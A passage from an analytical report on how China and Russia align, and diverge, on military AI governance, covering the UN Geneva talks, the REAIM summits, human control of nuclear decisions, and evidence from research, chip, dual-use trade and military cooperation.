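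In a working paper for the UN's informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the Russian Federation (2026) said it was premature to discuss restrictions before states agree on definitions, including the definition of AI itself. It wanted human rights and ethics kept out of the discussion, and it objected to "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective notions. However, the same paper lists reliability among the advantages of military AI, and greater reliability among the ways to keep a weapon under human control.

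At the same talks, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called for "responsible" military use of AI and said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Russia, in its paper, rejects "responsible application" as a basis for global discussion, arguing that nobody has agreed who would judge responsibility or how. It says the idea lets one group of countries write rules that suit itself and hold back countries it considers "undesirable". This complaint resembles the language of the joint statements, but Russia is objecting to a word that China uses.

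China and Russia agree on some procedural points, as both want decisions by consensus and a role for the UN. Russia's paper also opposes "discriminatory" export controls and calls for equal access to AI, which are familiar Chinese themes. The two countries share some positions on scope as well. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted in 2025 on keeping the word "lethal" in the group's description of the weapons it covers. Most other states wanted to drop the word because it could leave a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property. Neither China nor Russia joined the 42 states that declared in September 2025 that they were ready to move to negotiations. If the two delegations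 coordinate in Geneva, they most likely do so to keep the group's subject narrow, but American and Israeli support for the word "lethal" shows that China and Russia could have reached that position without coordinating.

### Geneva, November 2026

The group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the Convention's review conference of 16 to 21 November had to decide what came next. Russia delayed the conference on its first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

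Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. During the last night, its supporters dropped the word "protocol" and then accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". By around 2 a.m., the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation is said to have told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Both phrases had been removed by 3:30, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that they have two years to propose rules, which could be binding or optional.

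Løvold blames Russia and the United States and does not mention China. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition. Because the decisive bargaining took place in private, these accounts are weak evidence of what China argued for. They suggest that China did not lead the resistance. If China had agreed with Russia to defend a common position that night, it left Russia to defend that position with American help.

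The result lets any party veto the next stage, which protects China's interests as well as Russia's. China can keep supporting a ban on the narrow class of weapons it calls unacceptable, with little risk of having to accept a broader ban.

### The summits on responsible military AI

Governments have also discussed military AI outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits in 2023 and also sponsor the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI, which probably helps explain why Russia has voted against them.

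The first summit, in The Hague, closed with a "call to action" that roughly sixty countries endorsed. The Dutch government's published list of them includes China and the United States but not Russia, which the organisers had not invited. Some accounts nevertheless count Russia among the endorsing countries, even while saying that it did not attend. Russia's later statements are consistent with the Dutch list. In its 2026 paper, Russia called the summits "destructive" and complained that a narrow circle was preparing standards there to impose on everyone else.

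China took part in the summits but became more cautious. It endorsed the 2023 text, then attended the 2024 Seoul summit without endorsing its "blueprint for action". At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 after a postponement, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not. China's record is now closer to Russia's, since neither has signed anything at the last two summits, but China still takes part in the process while declining particular texts, whereas Russia disputes that the process should exist.

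### Human control of nuclear and other decisions

China made its most specific public commitment on military AI with the United States. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment covers only that decision, and leaves both countries free to use AI in early-warning systems or in the analysis a president would rely on.

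A second understanding, from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, may go further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported that month. Bessent's statement is so far the only source for this promise. No written statement from the talks contains it, and China's account has only a more general line about keeping AI under human control.

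Russia accepts human control in principle but lets each government decide what it means. In the June 2026 paper, Russia says that control need not be "direct", and that a state can ensure it by limiting a weapon's targets or operating time, training its operators, testing it, or supervising how its parts are made and scrapped. A weapon that chose its own targets for an hour within a set area could count as under human control. Shen's phrase "at all times" sounds far stricter, although he did not define control either.

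Russia was one of nine states to oppose the 2025 resolution demanding human control and oversight over the command and communication systems of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States also opposed it, though they had publicly pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. A vote against the text is therefore poor evidence that a government wants to automate its nuclear forces. Unlike those three states, Russia has made no comparable pledge, with China or with anyone else, although the UN Secretary-General has urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that only humans will decide on nuclear use, as Bruun and colleagues report.

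Xi, Putin and Trump had an obvious opportunity to address AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed on a "peace declaration". *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, a Reuters report (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026), says the declaration covers a reaffirmation that a nuclear war should never be fought, reform of the UN, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials in international courts. The report does not mention AI. The Geneva conference was in its fourth day, and Russia's delegates spent the following night refusing to accept the word "negotiate".

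## How analysts read the alignment, and what measured cooperation shows

Most analysts agree that China and Russia have drawn closer since 2022, but they disagree about whether the joint statements amount to an alliance and how much shared technology supports the passages on AI.

### An alliance in all but name?

The Japanese China specialist Chisako Masuo thinks they do amount to one. Masuo's *2023 年中ロ共同声明と世界の分断* ("The 2023 China–Russia joint statement and the division of the world") compares the 2023 statement with the one issued in February 2022, just before the invasion of Ukraine. The Chinese text grew from 7,460 characters to 9,184 and from four sections to nine, and security moved to the start of the passages on bilateral cooperation. The two presidents accused unnamed powers of unilateralism and power politics in 2022, and of "hegemonism" in 2023.

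Masuo relies most on that word, which China once used to accuse the Soviet Union. She says China stopped using it against particular countries in official documents after 1982, when it gave up naming a main enemy. She takes its return to mean that China and Russia now see the West as the main enemy. She thinks they have become allies in practice and avoid the term only because they define alliances as something Western countries have.

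The vocabulary did change, but not only in China's statements with Russia. A month before the 2023 statement, China's foreign ministry had published a long paper attacking American hegemony. Masuo's inference about AI is weaker. She notes that AI appears in the 2023 list of fields for new kinds of cooperation, and concludes that China was offering Russia a share in its most prized growth industries on terms that no other country gets. One item in a list is weak evidence for that, and three years later the two presidents were still only exploring a mechanism for cooperation on software.

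The American scholars Hamilton and Stent also use the word "alliance", with more reservations. Their *Limits to the No-Limits Partnership* (2026), a study funded by the US military's European Command, describes an "informal anti-U.S. alliance" that rests on convenience and makes Russian officials uneasy about their junior position. *Beijing and Moscow's Durable Authoritarian Alignment*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, cites the muted Chinese and Russian responses to American military action in Venezuela and Iran as a sign that the alignment has limits.

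### A partnership with borders

Przychodniak looked for such limits in the statements themselves. He compared the Chinese texts from 2022 to 2025, noting what each one added or dropped, and used a free online word-cloud generator to find the most common words. These include "cooperation", "security" and "development", which are probably common in most diplomatic communiqués, so his close reading is more informative. The Arctic, for example, received one sentence in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 the two governments promised a joint subcommittee and work on polar ships, but in 2025 they said less about the region again, which Przychodniak attributes partly to Russian worries about China's growing role there. None of the four texts mentions Power of Siberia 2, the gas pipeline that Russia badly wants.

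He also notes that in their 2023 statement the two countries opposed stationing nuclear weapons abroad, but within days Putin announced that Russia would put some in Belarus, and China hardly reacted. If a fairly clear sentence about nuclear weapons had so little effect, a vaguer one about the "proper handling" of military AI is unlikely to constrain either country's armed forces.

Przychodniak finds that a single general remark on technology in 2022 grew into promises to work together in the UN, BRICS and the bodies that set telecommunications and industrial standards, and into support for Chinese initiatives. Nearly all of this concerns rules. The exception is a paragraph in the 2025 statement that mentions developing military technology as one aim of military cooperation. The study contains some small factual errors, such as naming Russia as the host of the 2025 Shanghai Cooperation Organisation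 summit, which was held in Tianjin, China, but they don't affect the main argument. Przychodniak expects the differences to persist without endangering the partnership, as long as the present regimes last.

The 2026 summit fitted this pattern. Lozinskaya (2026), writing for the Asia Society, notes that Putin left with many signed documents but without Xi's approval for the pipeline. She still finds the pledge on military AI alarming, because it came as military cooperation was growing and the technology had few safeguards.

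### Agreement on rules

From Cyberia, a newsletter on Russian digital policy, analyzes the 2026 statement in *Putin and Xi Plan for Co(de)dependence*. The article argues that the two countries agree on norms for cyberspace and AI, but that practical cooperation has "natural limits" because each wants control over its own digital systems. Software is one example. Russia has replaced Western programs largely with open-source code written by Western or international teams, and its cybersecurity officials are unlikely to welcome Chinese software into Russian industry because they are well aware of Chinese espionage. In the 2026 statement, the two presidents also committed to a satellite navigation roadmap for 2026–2030, but they have no such dated plan for AI.

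Wishnick (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the relationship as a whole in *Russia and China's Grand Strategy*, arguing that the two countries are aligned against American power but not "in lockstep", and often act in parallel rather than together. This describes their record on military AI better than coordinated rule-making does, since Russia voted against the UN resolutions on the subject and China did not.

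*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares Chinese and Russian writing on AI in war, mostly from military journals, published between January 2014 and October 2024. It sorts the references to AI by theme and condenses them into seven core assumptions on the Russian side and six on the Chinese. It finds the two countries' views "quite close", above all in the belief that victory will go to the side with superior information and the ability to use it. These views do not amount to a shared doctrine. China's military and Communist Party leaders define the official concept of how warfare is changing, while Russian writers still argue about theirs.

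That gives some support to the Russian Foreign Ministry's claim, made after the first consultations, that the two countries' approaches were close. But Chinese and Russian officers both study the American armed forces closely, and Puranen and Kukkola expect a change in American thinking about AI to affect both militaries. The two could have arrived at similar ideas without consulting each other.

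### Chinese and Russian readings

Chinese scholars tend to present the partnership as a model for other countries, and often as a Chinese model. Wishnick quotes Cui Heng of East China Normal University, who recommends it to countries that want to escape domination by a single power. Sun Zhuangzhi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences sees some consensus in Russia's endorsement of China's principles for global governance, but points out that China proposed many of the ideas. The AI passages fit that description well. Zhang Yao, another Chinese researcher, values the lack of an alliance because it keeps either country from being dragged into the other's wars.

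Russian scholars are more concerned with the two countries' relative status. Alexander Lukin of the Russian Academy of Sciences argues that China and Russia must cooperate without either dominating. Igor Denisov, at a Moscow university affiliated with the foreign ministry, says that trade figures understate what China gains, because prolonged Western pressure makes the two countries indispensable to each other. Most of these scholars work for state institutions and risk consequences if they disagree publicly. *A “Superior Relationship”* (Wishnick 2023) reports that China has restricted critical commentary on the war and on relations with Russia since the invasion.

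Alexander Gabuev, a Russian analyst based in Berlin, is far blunter. In *With Putin in Charge, Russia's Vassalage to China Will Only Deepen*, he blames Putin for choosing dependence when Russia should be restoring some balance to its foreign policy (Gabuev, 2025). Wishnick had objected to the idea of vassalage two years earlier, pointing out that North Korea relies on China for about 90% of its trade and Beijing still can't control its nuclear programme. Russia has more to sell and more partners than North Korea. Its votes on military AI slightly support her view, because an obedient vassal would not have opposed resolutions that China was content to let pass.

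The most optimistic account of cooperation on AI itself comes from business. Zhang Zhehao, an official of Shenzhen's AI industry association, told a forum in Kazan in August 2026 that the two countries complement each other, according to Sputnik's *专家：俄中在AI领域的合作将惠及两国人民，并能成为两国战略技术伙伴关系的新方向* (2026). He said China has experience applying AI, while Russia is strong in basic science, algorithms and the training of mathematicians. He suggested joint work in industry, public services and scientific research.

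### Joint papers and investment

In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tried to measure the two countries' AI cooperation by counting joint research papers. It found 296 English-language papers from 2010 to 2019, about 2% of Russia's AI output and less than 0.1% of China's. The yearly number grew fourteenfold over the decade, but from a very small number. Chinese and American researchers produced nearly 129 times as many joint papers. CSET's ratios also imply that Russians wrote about two and a half times as many AI papers with Americans as with Chinese colleagues.

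CSET also found 12 private AI investment deals between the two countries from 2016 to 2019, worth $879 million, plus five of undisclosed value. Most of the money went from Russia to China. Disclosed investment fell from $517 million in 2017 to $80 million in 2019 and none in 2020, then rose to over $300 million by January 2021. With so few deals, one or two large ones can look like a trend.

These figures support Przychodniak's view over Masuo's, but only for the period before the invasion. Sanctions have since cut Russia off from many Western partners, which may well have pushed its researchers towards China, but no comparable public count seems to cover the war years. CSET's method also leaves out papers in Chinese or Russian, state funding and anything classified. Bryanski wrote in *Russia's Sberbank plans joint AI research with China as DeepSeek leaps forward* (Reuters, February 2025)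 that little was publicly known about the depth or scope of AI cooperation, including its military side.

### Sberbank, chips and Chinese models

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, also develops GigaChat, the country's flagship AI model. Vialko reported in *Russia seeks to collaborate with China on artificial intelligence* that around New Year 2025 Putin ordered the bank and the government to cooperate further with China on AI research. A month later, a senior executive told Bryanski that the bank was planning joint projects with Chinese researchers.

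In April 2026 Moscow State University created a closed AI centre around Putin's daughter Katerina Tikhonova, according to Hamilton and Stent, with plans for joint laboratories at a Russian–Chinese university in Shenzhen. In September a Russian–Chinese expert council on AI met for the first time, in Irkutsk. The Siberian news site SIA describes the council's job as synchronising the two countries' technology stacks, the layers of hardware and software that AI runs on. If this happens, it will go further than agreeing on rules. Hamilton and Stent doubt that much joint development will follow. They expect Chinese companies to acquire the skills or intellectual property they want and then carry on alone.

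Chips are a better test, because China has too few of its best ones and someone has to decide who gets them. During Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. Reuters noted that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were rushing to order the most advanced of these, Huawei's Ascend 950. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* predicted a long wait for the Russians. A close ally might expect priority, but Gref's wording suggests that Sberbank had not been promised it. However, VTB, a state-owned Russian bank, has begun using Chinese graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI, according to Hamilton and Stent. Any quiet deliveries to the armed forces would not show up in public remarks or company reports.

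Chinese models have spread in Russia more easily than Chinese chips. Hamilton and Stent report that DeepSeek's model has become the most popular large language model in the country. This is evidence of dependence more than of cooperation between governments, since anyone can download DeepSeek's models and a Russian company can use them without an agreement with Beijing.

In November 2025 Putin called "critical dependence on foreign AI systems" unacceptable, as quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. In mid-2026, according to a news report carried by Euronext, he said that Russia was one of only three countries able to build its own models, which it could use in government and defence. A Russian model that runs on Chinese chips would still leave Russia dependent on a foreign supplier.

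### Dual-use goods

The strongest evidence for a bloc comes from trade in dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Western governments keep a list of 50 items, many of them electronic, that Russia needs for its weapons. Hamilton and Stent report that China has exported nearly $18 billion worth of these items to Russia since the invasion, including over $4 billion in 2025, and that these exports account for more than 85% of Russia's imports in those categories. They conclude that Russia could not have fought for so long without military imports from China.

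Some of the growth figures are less dramatic than they look. Chinese exports of chipmaking machinery to Russia in 2024 and 2025 combined were more than 550 times the 2021 figure, but that figure covers only one year and was close to zero. The totals also leave out goods that reach Russia through Central Asia. They are weak evidence about AI in particular, because customs categories don't show whether a processor will go into a missile, a drone or a data centre.

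The trade also does not look like a single state programme. Wishnick cites an analysis by the investigative site The Insider, which found that about 4,000 of some 6,000 exporters of sanctioned goods to Russia in 2024–25 were Chinese companies. Many of them seem to be motivated by profit, and they respond to risk. Shipments of the listed goods fell steeply in the first half of 2024, after the US Treasury threatened secondary sanctions on suppliers to Russia's arms industry. Hamilton and Stent report that large Chinese state banks have curtailed or suspended yuan payments from Russia for the same reason, and that smaller banks charge high fees. Beijing has let its banks protect their access to Western markets, though it could have ordered them to accept the risk.

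China also withholds some of its own technology. It has restricted exports of its Loongson processors and kept Russian firms out of its semiconductor supply chains. Chinese companies sell Russia finished goods but generally avoid producing strategic technology with Russian firms.

American military analysts disagree about how much of Russia's military AI is Chinese. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, says that Russia has "leaned heavily on China for AI-enabled weaponry". It cites Sberbank's work with Chinese researchers, but describes the bank's military projects as only rumoured. The Jamestown Foundation describes Russian forces adapting smuggled components, which the title of its piece calls Western chips. Both accounts could be true of different weapons, but the Sberbank example is weak evidence for a claim about weapons.

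### Suspicion between the partners

In 2025 The New York Times obtained a classified document from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, that calls China "the enemy". According to Hamilton and Stent's summary, the FSB warns that Chinese intelligence is seeking Russian military technology and lessons from the war in Ukraine. It tells officers to collect data from the Chinese messaging app WeChat and to warn Russians who work closely with China, but to avoid publicly mentioning Chinese intelligence as a potential enemy. Counter-intelligence officers are expected to be suspicious, so the document does not show that Putin shares their view. But such officers would have to approve, or at least tolerate, a joint AI project.

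They have reasons for their suspicion. The two countries agreed in 2009 and again in 2015 not to carry out cyberattacks on each other. According to Hamilton and Stent, hacking groups linked to the Chinese government have still targeted Russian work on drones, satellite communications and nuclear submarines, with a spike just after the 2022 invasion. Wishnick recounts that Russia's digital ministry also warned of growing dependence on equipment from Huawei and other Chinese companies, in a leaked assessment that Bloomberg published in April 2023.

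### Military cooperation that the counts miss

The two armed forces have worked together in secret despite their distrust. According to European intelligence agencies and documents that Reuters obtained, about 200 Russian soldiers trained in China in drone warfare and mine clearance under a July 2025 agreement, and some later returned to Ukraine. Wishnick also describes hacked documents from 2023 and 2024, which The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde published in July 2026. If genuine, they show that the two countries collaborated on countering the Starlink satellite network and on missile defence, and that Russian forces tested Chinese drone technology on the battlefield.

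None of this is specifically about AI, but drones are now one of the main military uses of AI, and Russia can offer China combat experience that can't be gained in a laboratory. This is also the best evidence against judging the partnership by papers and investment alone. The hacked documents date from around the time of the first consultations on military AI, in February 2024, and the Russian press release on those talks mentions no projects of this kind.
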